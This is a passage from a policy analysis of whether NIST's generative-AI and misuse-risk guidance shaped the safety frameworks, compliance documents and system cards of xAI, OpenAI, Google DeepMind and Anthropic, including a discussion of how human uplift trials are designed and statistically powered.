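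The second draft weakened the wording on independent red teams and cancelled releases, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, asked for neither change in its letter. A developer might have asked for them separately, or the institute might have made them on its own initiative, perhaps to suit smaller companies. CDT wanted the opposite on independence, and asked the institute in its second set of comments to encourage developers to include independent experts in their red teams.

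Industry also had less direct ways to contribute. On March 14, 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (2025) sent comments that drew on a working group of 20 people from leading AI labs, other companies, universities and civil society. The institute proposed a new Practice 6.6, on checking how well a developer detects and stops misuse. NIST hasn't published a third draft that would show whether it accepted the proposal.

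Companies don't appear to have dictated the changes. The Forum got a more favorable account of marginal risk and more room to withhold details, but think tanks and civil society groups can also point to changes they sought. The leading companies probably had more influence earlier, when they supplied the published examples that the first draft was built around.

### What was new in July 2024

The first draft's footnotes suggest which recommendations went beyond the leading developers' public practice. If the institute cited company policies for monitoring but only a research paper for safe harbors, it may have had no good company example of the latter to cite.

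This method is rough. The draft cites only a research paper for bounties, although companies were already describing bounty programmes as a way of keeping their 2023 promises to the White House. The recommendations below are therefore only candidates, and readers should check each one against what each developer had published by July 2024 before relying on it.

| Recommendation in the first draft | Support cited | Second draft |
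|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold of unacceptable risk for each threat profile | Research paper | Removed |
| State the period for which red-team results should hold | None | Removed |
| Record capability forecasts before development, then later measurements | None | Kept in a different form |
| Promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or restrict their accounts | Research paper | Kept |
| Consider giving vetted outside researchers models with fewer safeguards | Research paper | Kept |
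| Send verified reports of misuse to incident databases in a machine-readable format | Research papers | Kept, with "standardized" in place of "machine-readable" |

Thresholds are the weakest test of NIST's influence, because the Seoul commitments called for them two months before NIST did. A company that adopted a safe harbor policy in 2025 might have been responding to the paper NIST cites, which had already proposed the idea.

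A stated period of validity for red-team results is better evidence of NIST's influence, because it's so specific. A red team might fail to break a model's safeguards in March, and then someone might publish a method that works in June, so a developer that follows the recommendation would say how long it expects the March result to remain valid. Few developers would think to include that in a system card on their own. If one started doing so in late 2024, the first draft would be a plausible source, even without a citation. The forecasts are also fairly distinctive, provided that the developer publishes both the forecast and the later result.

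The baseline for the second draft has to move to January 2025. By then the US and UK institutes had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the new appendices cite those tests. A developer that took part could have learned a method directly from the government testers months before it appeared in AI 800-1.

### Could the guidance still move slower firms?

A document that only described what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing could still change what other companies do. Schuett and colleagues expected that some developers had already adopted many of the practices and others had not. They also counted 13 developers that had promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 but hadn't yet done so. A free list of practices and records could save a company with a small safety team a lot of work.

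The second draft contains a method that seems designed for such companies. Suppose a large developer has measured in a laboratory study how much its model helps novices make a virus. A smaller developer can't afford that study, but it can give both models the same questions about laboratory troubleshooting. If its own model does much worse, and the larger developer's model gave novices little help, the smaller developer has some reason to think its model's risk is manageable. The U.S. AI Safety Institute called this kind of comparison especially valuable for organisations with limited resources.

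Companies may also have a commercial reason to adopt the guidance. The Institute for Security and Technology argued that companies that comply with relevant standards will be better prepared to compete for government contracts and probably more attractive to investors. This would be a more convincing explanation for a company's behaviour if a contract named AI 800-1. General claims about the benefits of good risk management don't show that anyone adopted these guidelines.

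The main difficulty is that the Seoul commitments could explain many of the same changes. More persuasive evidence would come from a company that hadn't signed the commitments, had no comparable policy in July 2024, and then adopted several of NIST's practices within a year or so. The evidence would be stronger if the company also used NIST's less common terms, such as "proxy models", or kept the records that AI 800-1 lists for each practice. An internal plan or a statement from the staff responsible would be better still, if it explained which practices they had lacked and which they introduced after reading the draft.

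A company that took its safeguards from AI 800-1 would have changed because of NIST, even if every one of those safeguards had started out in a competitor's policy. This argument compares the slower company with its own earlier practice, so it wouldn't matter that Anthropic had been doing the same thing since 2023.

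## Which developers' safety frameworks cite the two documents?

Four recent safety frameworks, two from xAI and one each from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do not mention AI 600-1 or AI 800-1. OpenAI's framework and both of xAI's name the AI RMF in one sentence each. Google DeepMind's doesn't name any NIST text.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The result above holds for three of them. It does not show whether the other nine (Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic) cite either document, or whether OpenAI does in its older Preparedness Framework, which it still uses alongside its newer text.

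xAI (2025) dated its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework December 30, 2025, and xAI (2026) rewrote it with effect from June 30, 2026. Between those dates came version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| Framework | Date and version | NIST text named | Wording | Kind of citation | AI 600-1 or AI 800-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
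| xAI | December 30, 2025 | AI RMF | "references standards such as" | Weak alignment claim | Neither |
| Google DeepMind | April 17, 2026 (3.1) | None | None | None | Neither |
| OpenAI | May 28, 2026 | AI RMF | "informed by" | Alignment claim | Neither |
| xAI | June 30, 2026 | AI RMF | "references standards such as" | Weak alignment claim | Neither |
| xAI | June 30, 2026 | SP 800-171 Rev. 3 | "adopted based on" | Alignment claim, security only | Neither |

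The fifth column shows how closely each company ties its practice to the NIST text it does name. xAI's sentence on the AI RMF is close to a bare named reference. It counts as an alignment claim only because xAI adds that it integrates such standards into its benchmarks and safeguards. xAI doesn't identify a benchmark or safeguard that came from the AI RMF in either version.

A keyword search of these documents turns up some false hits. xAI called its August 2025 framework a "Risk Management Framework" and shortened that to "RMF", so a search for "RMF" finds xAI's name for its own policy. A search for "800-1" also matches SP 800-171, an unrelated set of security requirements for organisations that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. Outside comparisons can also mislead. Samadi compares the Generative AI Profile with OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, but neither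 company makes that comparison itself.

### What SB 53 requires on standards

California's SB 53 gives large developers a reason to mention national standards whether or not they use them. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires each to publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, the first of which is "Incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into the framework. The Act doesn't define a national standard, name any NIST document or require developers to adopt a particular standard. A company could therefore plausibly address this subject by citing the AI RMF without the narrower AI 600-1 or AI 800-1. Those two are also slightly awkward to cite as national standards, since AI 600-1 is voluntary guidance and AI 800-1 never got past a second draft.

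The clause applies to few companies. A frontier developer has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below the computing threshold, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the smaller developers on METR's list may also fall outside the law, in which case they have no legal reason to discuss standards.

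A large developer covered by the Act must comply with its own framework and must not make materially misleading statements about doing so, though the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. So when xAI writes that it evaluates standards such as the AI RMF during annual reviews, it takes on a duty to hold those reviews. It would be much harder to show that xAI had failed to "integrate" the AI RMF into its safeguards, because it is unclear what would count as a failure.

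The Act could eventually produce better evidence than the standards clause does. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a company adds a test because of a NIST document, the justification is the natural place to say so.

### Did the law bring the citations in?

Most of the best-known frameworks predate California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 15, 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 14, Meta's framework of July 14, xAI's of August 20 and Google DeepMind's of September 22.

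The sentences in which xAI and OpenAI name the AI RMF look a lot like answers to the clause.

| Item in SB 53 | xAI, December 2025 | OpenAI, May 2026 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National standards | AI RMF | AI RMF | AI RMF |
| International standards | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO 42001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Industry-consensus best practices | Frontier Model Forum | METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, and "industry best practices" | Not in the sentence |

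ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. OpenAI's wording is especially close to the statute's, describing its approach as "informed by emerging national and international AI risk management standards". xAI stated that its December version complied with the Act.

This is suggestive but not conclusive, because xAI's sentence may already have been in its August 2025 framework. If the law did prompt these sentences, they mention the AI RMF because of the California Legislature, and the citations are very little evidence of whether anyone at either company found NIST's guidance useful.

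The Legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, and its concern was inconsistent and insufficient reporting. Lawfare likewise described the obligations as formalising what a few developers already did. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, treated the bill, which followed Newsom's veto of SB 1047 the year before, as a light-touch transparency measure. A law of this kind is good at getting companies to describe their practices, so it will probably produce many citations of standards and fewer changes of method.

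A more sympathetic explanation for the scarce citations is that the standards don't fit frontier models. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) argued that AI risk management standards are harder to apply to these models because they were designed for systems that predate general-purpose AI and are updated less regularly than company frameworks. The memo also called for developers to move towards shared structures and terms, which it found lacking in their frameworks. The criticism of standards is fair for the AI RMF, but it applies less well to AI 600-1, which NIST wrote for generative models, and AI 800-1, which it wrote for the most capable ones.

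### Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate compliance documents

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control, as well as Anthropic's tiers for evaluating capabilities, the protection of model weights, and incident response. In the announcement, Anthropic described much of it as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years" and traced those practices to its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy.

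The announcement doesn't mention NIST, which is no evidence either way about whether the framework does. The law requires the framework to address national standards, so it is the most likely place for Anthropic to cite one. But Anthropic's own description makes it hard to credit NIST with the contents. If Anthropic already had most of these practices in 2023, a citation of AI 600-1 beside one of them would only link an existing practice to the document after the fact. A citation beside a new practice would be stronger evidence of NIST's influence, and the phrase "much of" in Anthropic's description allows for some new practices.

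Anthropic has gone further with an international standard. Its *Voluntary Commitments* reports that the company achieved accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001 for its AI management system. NIST offers no equivalent certificate, so a developer that wants one to show customers has a reason to pursue the ISO standard.

OpenAI's text is more revealing because readers can compare it with the policy it builds on. When OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new document applies relevant parts of that approach to specific legal duties, chiefly SB 53 and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

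OpenAI openly relabelled its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in the May 2026 document. In the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known threats. The May 2026 document defines "Tier 2" in almost the same words. The old "Critical" threshold, which covers novel threats and fully automated production, has become "Tier 3". The new labels probably come from the EU Code, which asks its signatories to define "systemic risk tiers".

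The risk categories did change. The Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The Frontier Governance Framework covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI sets out tiers for all of these except harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

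OpenAI's framework names the NIST AI Risk Management Framework only as one item in a list, and no tier, test or safeguard in the document depends on it. The security section relies instead on four standards from the ISO 27000 family and on SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor checks security controls over a period of time.

A citation is also weaker evidence of a developer's practice when its compliance documents are separate from its safety framework. OpenAI cites the AI RMF in text written for regulators, while its Preparedness Framework defines its own approach to severe risks. A NIST citation in a compliance document doesn't show whether the people who design the tests use NIST's guidance.

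### Google DeepMind cites RAND instead

A member of GovAI's team wrote approvingly in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google didn't appear to have produced a separate compliance framework, as Anthropic and OpenAI had.

It's a little surprising that version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* names no NIST text. Its first footnote lists the wider work that informs it: a UK government paper on safety processes, a METR page, policies from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Frontier Model Forum's technical reports. The footnote in version 3.0, from September 2025, was nearly the same. Version 3.1, published after SB 53 took effect, adds a link to Anthropic's announcement of its SB 53 framework but still cites no national standard. If Google relies on version 3.1 to satisfy SB 53, it addresses the law's standards clause rather indirectly.

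Google does cite and apply one outside document, a set of security levels for protecting model weights published by RAND, a US research organisation. Google assigns one of these levels to each capability threshold. It recommends level 3 for a model that could substantially accelerate AI development and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. Version 3.1 of Google's framework raised the recommendation for misuse of CBRN, cyber and manipulative capabilities from level 2 to a new "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google's examples include background checks for staff with sensitive access and dedicated insider risk teams.

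Google also specifies in a footnote that it is adopting RAND's goals and principles for each level, not the concrete measures that RAND lists. A reader can use the RAND report to find out roughly what Google recommends for a given model.

Google can also accept a lower level of security than recommended if it judges that level adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Even so, the recommendation is a method citation because it ties a security practice to RAND's levels. Nothing in Google's, OpenAI's or xAI's texts ties a practice to AI 600-1 or AI 800-1 in this way. Google could have used AI 800-1 for the same purpose, since it has an objective on protecting weights. RAND's levels may have been more convenient because they come in grades that a developer can match to its own thresholds.

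### What changed between xAI's two versions

xAI offers the best comparison of all, since it rewrote its framework within six months and named outside sources both times.

| Subject | December 30, 2025 | June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | One sentence | One sentence |
| Main risk categories | Malicious use; loss of control | CBRN; offensive cyber; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Conditions for release | Two numerical limits, plus other reviews | Acceptable risk, judged with risk tiers and safety margins, without figures |
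| Named tests | Six | None |
| Security standard | None named | NIST SP 800-171 Rev. 3 |
| NIST staff | Among the experts who helped identify dangerous steps | Not mentioned |

The sentence on the AI RMF barely changed. In December, xAI wrote that it referenced NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and best practices from the Frontier Model Forum, evaluated them in annual reviews, and integrated them into its benchmarks and safeguards. Its one example was "aligning WMDP with biosecurity consensus", which doesn't involve NIST. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. In June, xAI removed the example and the mention of the Forum but kept the rest. The AI RMF has no test questions to integrate into a benchmark, so it's hard to know what xAI means by integrating it.

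The EU Code, by contrast, changed the framework's terms and structure. xAI cites the Code's safety and security chapter in two footnotes, one for terminology and one for the choice of four risk domains, which replaced the December version's two categories. The Code's term "systemic risk", which xAI hadn't used in December, now appears throughout. xAI reorganised the text to follow the steps of identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and mitigating them. Under analysis it lists five activities, from gathering background information to monitoring after release. It also promises a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and names events that may trigger smaller ones.

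xAI would only have to delete half a sentence if it removed the AI RMF, but without the EU Code it would have to rename its risk domains, find new headings and rewrite most of its procedure. A count of mentions would miss this difference because both citations are brief.

However, a citation that reshaped a document may have changed much less in practice. xAI includes a subsection on how it addresses each of its four domains except harmful manipulation, the only one it hadn't discussed at all in December. It defines that risk but describes no test or safeguard specific to it. The company may have such tests and not have published them, but on this evidence xAI has added the risk to its document because of the Code and has not yet added a method for addressing it.

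The rewrite also removed the parts of the December version that were easiest to check. Before release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI had built the question set with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and cited no NIST document for the limit. The model also had to show a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. That limit is very lenient, but outsiders could tell whether a model had met it. The June version refers to risk tiers without printing them. xAI may still apply both limits internally, but it now publishes less of what AI 600-1 recommends in action GV-1.3-002, which is to set minimum thresholds for deployment. The June version still names the profile's parent framework exactly as before.

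xAI seems to have added safeguards against cyberattacks because models improved, not because of any standard. In December, it relied on its basic refusal policy because outside assessments had found its models less able than a human professional. By June, it described frontier models as already able to help attackers meaningfully, and it listed further protections, including moderation filters and monitoring.

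### Where NIST does appear in xAI's text

The June version's reference to SP 800-171 is weak evidence that NIST influenced xAI's security. The measures listed beside it are encryption of the model weights, access controls based on staff roles, and real-time monitoring against unauthorised transfer. The December version had the same three measures but named no standard.

xAI now mentions SOC 2 Type II evaluations and promises a documented security goal, to be reviewed at least yearly, that identifies the attackers it means to stop. It may also have done a lot of work on SP 800-171 that it didn't describe, but "adopted based on" is looser than a claim to meet every requirement, and xAI doesn't indicate which requirements it has met. xAI also has a commercial reason to use this standard, because US defence contractors often have to follow it.

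The most specific mention of NIST is in the December version, and it names no NIST document. xAI says it identified the critical steps toward a biological or chemical weapon "in close collaboration" with experts at SecureBio, RAND, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium and NIST. The steps included planning, getting around controls on restricted supplies, and carrying out laboratory methods. xAI used filters to detect content on those topics in conversations and block the answer.

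This ties NIST to a working safeguard far more directly than the sentence on the AI RMF. The approach resembles AI 800-1's advice to describe the chain of tasks leading to harm, but this isn't a citation of that document. The same agency was working on both, so its staff may well have given xAI similar advice in person, or the idea may have come from SecureBio and NIST commented on a draft list. xAI doesn't report who contributed what, or when.

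In June, xAI removed the acknowledgement and the list of steps but kept the strategy of finding bottlenecks and blocking them. In the current version, xAI says it "references" the AI RMF but does not mention that NIST staff once helped design a filter.

### xAI's uncited sources

Parts of xAI's June text closely match other companies' frameworks without naming them. It describes CBRN risk as "models assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution" of a threat, wording that Google DeepMind had used in September 2025. Its definition of harmful manipulation also matches Google's. Its explanation of how xAI weighs the risk left over after safeguards, including "the scale and probability of harm", is nearly identical to a passage that OpenAI had published a month earlier. A sentence about legal and compliance reviews is also nearly identical to OpenAI's.

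The companies could have worked from the same source or used the same lawyers. METR (2025) released a template framework into the public domain, based mainly on the EU Code, so that developers could reuse its language. Either way, xAI's framework uses whole passages of industry wording without credit. It does credit the AI RMF, but takes no visible content from it, so its citations are a poor guide to which sources influenced it most.

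### Practices that match AI 800-1 without citing it

The frameworks also contain practices that resemble recommendations in AI 800-1, including a few that weren't clearly standard among leading developers in July 2024. Each has another plausible source.

One NIST recommendation was to consider giving vetted outside researchers models with fewer safeguards. In December 2025, xAI wrote that it "may" let its models answer otherwise blocked requests from highly trusted users, such as outside safety auditors, but it did not commit to doing so. The exception also covers large business customers, so its purpose only partly matches NIST's.

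The first draft of AI 800-1 also recommended stating how long red-team results should hold, one of NIST's more unusual ideas. OpenAI now promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, "including reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This is the nearest match, but it concerns conditions rather than a period of time, and covers the whole risk decision rather than a red team's findings. The promise also appears in a document designed around the EU Code, so the Code is the likelier origin.

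Marginal risk is a harder case because the idea is widespread. Google uses AI 800-1's term when it explains that releasing a model adds little risk if equally capable models with few safeguards are already public. SB 53 also includes a version of the idea, excluding harm from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form.

The companies and California law use different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from the tools available in 2021. Google defines its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI, but takes rival models into account when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. California's exclusion covers information available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't claim the exclusion just because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

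These differences can change the outcome of a risk assessment. For example, a new model might explain a dangerous procedure that search engines don't turn up but two rival models already explain. Under Google's approach, the rival models count towards treating the added risk as low, but under California's exclusion they don't. If AI 800-1 had standardised how developers calculate marginal risk, these companies' baselines ought to have converged by 2026, but they haven't.

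### Do developers that cite NIST have better frameworks?

A December 2025 study scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. It would be useful to know whether the developers that cite NIST scored higher than the rest.

None of the four texts from xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cites AI 600-1 or AI 800-1, so they don't allow a comparison between companies that cite these documents and companies that don't. xAI and OpenAI name the AI RMF, and Google DeepMind doesn't. If citing it had no connection with quality, both companies would still outscore Google DeepMind one time in three by chance.

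The study, from December 2025, also predates the frameworks that Google, OpenAI and xAI published between April and June 2026, so its scores don't cover them. Applying its xAI score to the new framework would be a serious mistake, because xAI rewrote so much of the text.

Checking all 12 frameworks would give only limited evidence of a link between citing AI 600-1 and scoring well. For example, three frameworks might cite it, all from companies that scored in the top six. Chance alone would produce that pattern about 9% of the time, because 20 of the 220 possible groups of three companies fall entirely within the top six. Only a very lopsided result, such as the three citing companies taking the top three places (1 chance in 220), would be hard to attribute to chance.

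Even that result could reflect staff size, since a company with a large policy staff can write a more thorough framework and is also more likely to have someone who has read AI 600-1. Comparing companies of similar size and legal exposure would help separate the effect of staff size from that of the document, but with 12 developers each group might have only two or three. Comparing successive versions of one company's framework largely avoids this problem. In xAI's framework, the AI RMF citation stayed almost the same between versions while the numerical limits disappeared.

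## Do system cards cite NIST, and did the tests they report change?

System cards and company-wide transparency reports are more closely tied to actual testing than safety frameworks are, so a method citation would be more informative there. As of July 23, 2026, Anthropic mentioned the AI RMF, but not AI 600-1 or AI 800-1, on its Transparency Hub, a web page where it reports on its voluntary commitments.

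The documents' absence from that page doesn't show whether Anthropic cites either one in its system cards. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon or Microsoft cite them in their system cards, responsible AI reports, or reports under the Hiroshima process, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers.

NIST's influence could also appear in the tests themselves. AI 800-1 discusses human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task. OpenAI published one six months before NIST released the first draft of AI 800-1, and Anthropic's later assessments of uplift use its own thresholds.

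### NIST on Anthropic's transparency page

Anthropic mentions NIST in a list of its own contributions to technical standards. In the August 28, 2025 edition, it wrote that it had collaborated with NIST on the AI RMF by sharing insights from its safety research for the "companion playbook". By July 2026, it had put the sentence in the present tense and added that it responds to NIST's requests for information, such as one on AI agent security. Neither version describes Anthropic changing a test or safeguard on NIST's advice.

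Anthropic's 2025 link goes to the AI RMF Playbook, a separate collection of suggestions for carrying out the framework. It therefore counts as a named reference to the AI RMF and its playbook, not as a citation of AI 600-1. The word "companion" could mislead a reader here, because AI 600-1 is also a companion to the AI RMF.

In the Hub, Anthropic also lists related voluntary commitments below most groups of practices. The nine commitments include the G7 code, the Seoul commitments and an accord on elections, but no NIST document. That may be because companies don't sign up to NIST guidance as they did to the Seoul commitments. Still, several of the practices resemble NIST's recommendations.

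| Practice | August 2025 | July 2026 | Similar NIST recommendation | Commitments listed in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Two-party controls | Two-party controls | Consider controls that take two people to operate (AI 800-1) | G7 code |
| Bounties | Private programmes for flaws in models and security | Programmes for flaws in classifiers and security | Pay bounties for flaws (AI 800-1) | G7 code; Trusted Tech Alliance |
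| Staff concerns | Three reporting channels, with confidentiality protections | The same three channels | Protect whistleblowers (AI 600-1, GV-2.1-005) | G7 code; Trusted Tech Alliance |
| Regular reports | System cards for each model family | System cards, plus Risk Reports every three to six months | Update transparency reports regularly (AI 800-1) | G7 code; Seoul commitments; Seoul AI Business Pledge |

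The clearest addition is the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its systems and decides whether to continue developing and deploying them. Independent parties can review these reports. They resemble AI 800-1 only in a general way, since the Safety Institute suggested updating reports with each major version of a model, while Anthropic publishes its reports on a schedule. They also appeared at least a year after the second draft, and SB 53 took effect between the two editions of the Hub. NIST's guidance may have been a source, but the timing isn't evidence for it.

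Anthropic also changed the risks for which it sets thresholds. In August 2025 it had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for autonomous AI research. By July 2026 its Responsible Scaling Policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic said the update reflected its current understanding of AI and of how to mitigate catastrophic risk. Dropping radiological and nuclear weapons from the voluntary policy would be an odd choice if Anthropic were taking its categories from AI 600-1, where the first listed risk covers all four kinds of weapon. Anthropic kept all four in its Frontier Compliance Framework.

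### Measuring uplift before the NIST drafts

A model can do well on a biology exam and still be of little use to someone trying to make a weapon. The person might not know what to ask, might not spot a wrong answer, or could have found the same information with a search engine. A human uplift trial tests more directly whether the model helps. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups, which makes it less likely that the more skilled ones end up in the same group, and give everyone the same task. The control group uses ordinary tools, usually the internet, and the other group also gets the model. Graders score the work, and the difference between the groups' average scores is the estimated uplift.

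OpenAI's study of AI-aided biological threats, published in January 2024, already had this design. Its 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned people within each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The biologists who got GPT-4 used a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The tasks covered five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release.

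GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for the biologists and by 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI said it ran the study to develop an early warning of biological risk, as part of its work under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework.

The lack of significance is less reassuring than it sounds, because the trial may have been too small to detect a real difference. A trial needs roughly 15.7/*d*<sup>2</sup> people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, where *d* is the difference divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores (a measure of how much individuals vary). If the biologists' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points (an illustrative figure), detecting a true difference of 0.88 points (*d* = 0.44) would take about 81 people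 per group. OpenAI had about 25 per group, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.6 points or more.

The second draft of AI 800-1 cites this study, so NIST did not originate the basic design of later developers' trials that compare people using the internet with people who also have an unrestricted model. NIST could still have persuaded more developers to run such trials, or to run them better.

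### Anthropic's 2025 trial

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies as of July 2025. It lists one trial, by Anthropic, and none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. OpenAI's entry is "None" despite the 2024 study, so the institute probably counted only trials of recent models.

In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic recruited participants through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

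Anthropic reported the results in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The control group scored 25% on average, against 42% for people using Sonnet 4 and 63% for people using Opus 4. Anthropic reported these as 1.7 times the control score for Sonnet 4 and about 2.5 times for Opus 4. Some plans written with Opus 4 still had critical errors that would have made them fail.

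Those gains are much larger than the ones OpenAI found, but comparing them doesn't give a clean measure of progress between the models because the two studies used different tasks, participants and scoring. Anthropic's groups were also small. By the same rule of thumb, a trial with 10 people per group can reliably detect only differences of at least 1.25 standard deviations.

The ratio depends heavily on the control group too. If a different handful of people had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the uplift from Opus 4 would have been about 3.2 times, and at 30% it would have been 2.1 times. The control score also limits how high the ratio can go. Even with perfect plans, the uplift can't exceed 4 times when the control score is 25%, or 2 times when it is 50%. If a developer sets its danger threshold at a fixed ratio, the threshold could therefore become harder to reach just because the control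 group did better, for instance because search engines had started to include AI answers.

Anthropic ran the trial to decide which protections its Responsible Scaling Policy required. It concluded that it could not rule out the need for stricter protections for Opus 4, so it released that model with them and released Sonnet 4 under the existing ones. The trial therefore contributed to a costly decision, but Anthropic made that decision under its own policy.

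The card came out four months after the second draft of AI 800-1, which advises developers to include human participants in biology tests, so the timing allows for some influence from NIST. The content of the test adds little evidence of it, because OpenAI had already compared an internet-only group with users of an unrestricted model. An outside firm graded the plans, which loosely resembles the first draft's recommendation that independent experts conduct red-teaming, but grading a trial is different from red-teaming, and the second draft had weakened that recommendation.

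The six entries of "None" are more informative about NIST's wider effect. If the second draft had persuaded developers generally to run trials with human participants, one might expect more than a single company on the list. However, six months is a short time to plan, run and publish a trial, and some companies may have kept theirs private. A company could also follow AI 800-1 without running its own trial, by comparing its model with one that another company had tested on people.

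### Uplift in the 2026 system cards

By 2026, Anthropic was separately assessing whether its models could help make known chemical and biological weapons ("CB-1" capabilities) and new ones ("CB-2" capabilities). In its system card covering Claude Mythos 5, it treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic called this judgment much less clear than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

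Anthropic judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up the work of people with expertise.

Anthropic's two summaries give an overall judgment without group sizes or scores, so they can't extend the numerical comparison between the 2024 and 2025 trials. They do show why repeating the 2025 trial would no longer be enough. Comparing novices with and without Claude can show whether it helps them make a known weapon, but very little about whether a team of trained biologists could make a new one. To test that, a developer would need expert participants and a much harder task. Experts are scarce, and if they do well without the model, the trial has less room to show an improvement.

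AI 800-1's threat profiles also require a developer to specify who the attacker is and what the attacker can already do. But OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework had already distinguished known from new threats, so it is a more obvious source for that distinction. Anthropic says it uses its own two thresholds, and neither judgment depends on a NIST practice.

The baseline has also become less clear. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". Read literally, "anywhere else" includes rival chatbots, whereas the control group in the 2025 trial had only basic internet resources.

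The choice of baseline can determine the result. Suppose the 2025 trial had also included a group using a rival company's chatbot, and that group had scored 55%. Opus 4's score of 63% would still be about 2.5 times the internet-only score, but only about 1.1 times the rival's. By 2026, the baseline for marginal risk in AI 800-1's sense would normally include other chatbots, and to apply it consistently, a developer would have to specify which ones.

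Anthropic changed its safeguards for biology because, it said, Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex tasks, which made the model valuable for medical research but dangerous if misused. The company wanted to widen access for legitimate researchers by improving its classifiers and running trusted access programmes. AI 800-1 lists both kinds of safeguard, but Anthropic attributed the change to the model's abilities and its users' needs.

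Anthropic uses the same approach for whole models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, covers two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra protections that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic says it released earlier models of this class in the same way. AI 800-1's advice to test with and without safeguards is especially relevant here, though a developer that sells both versions would have good reason to test both even without that advice.

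One passage looks closer to AI 800-1's advice on comparing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. A smaller developer using the second draft of AI 800-1 would reason similarly from a tested model to an untested one. But Anthropic was assessing the risk that a model would act against its developers' intentions, and AI 800-1 covers only deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic presents this assessment under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

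### NIST's own draft on uplift

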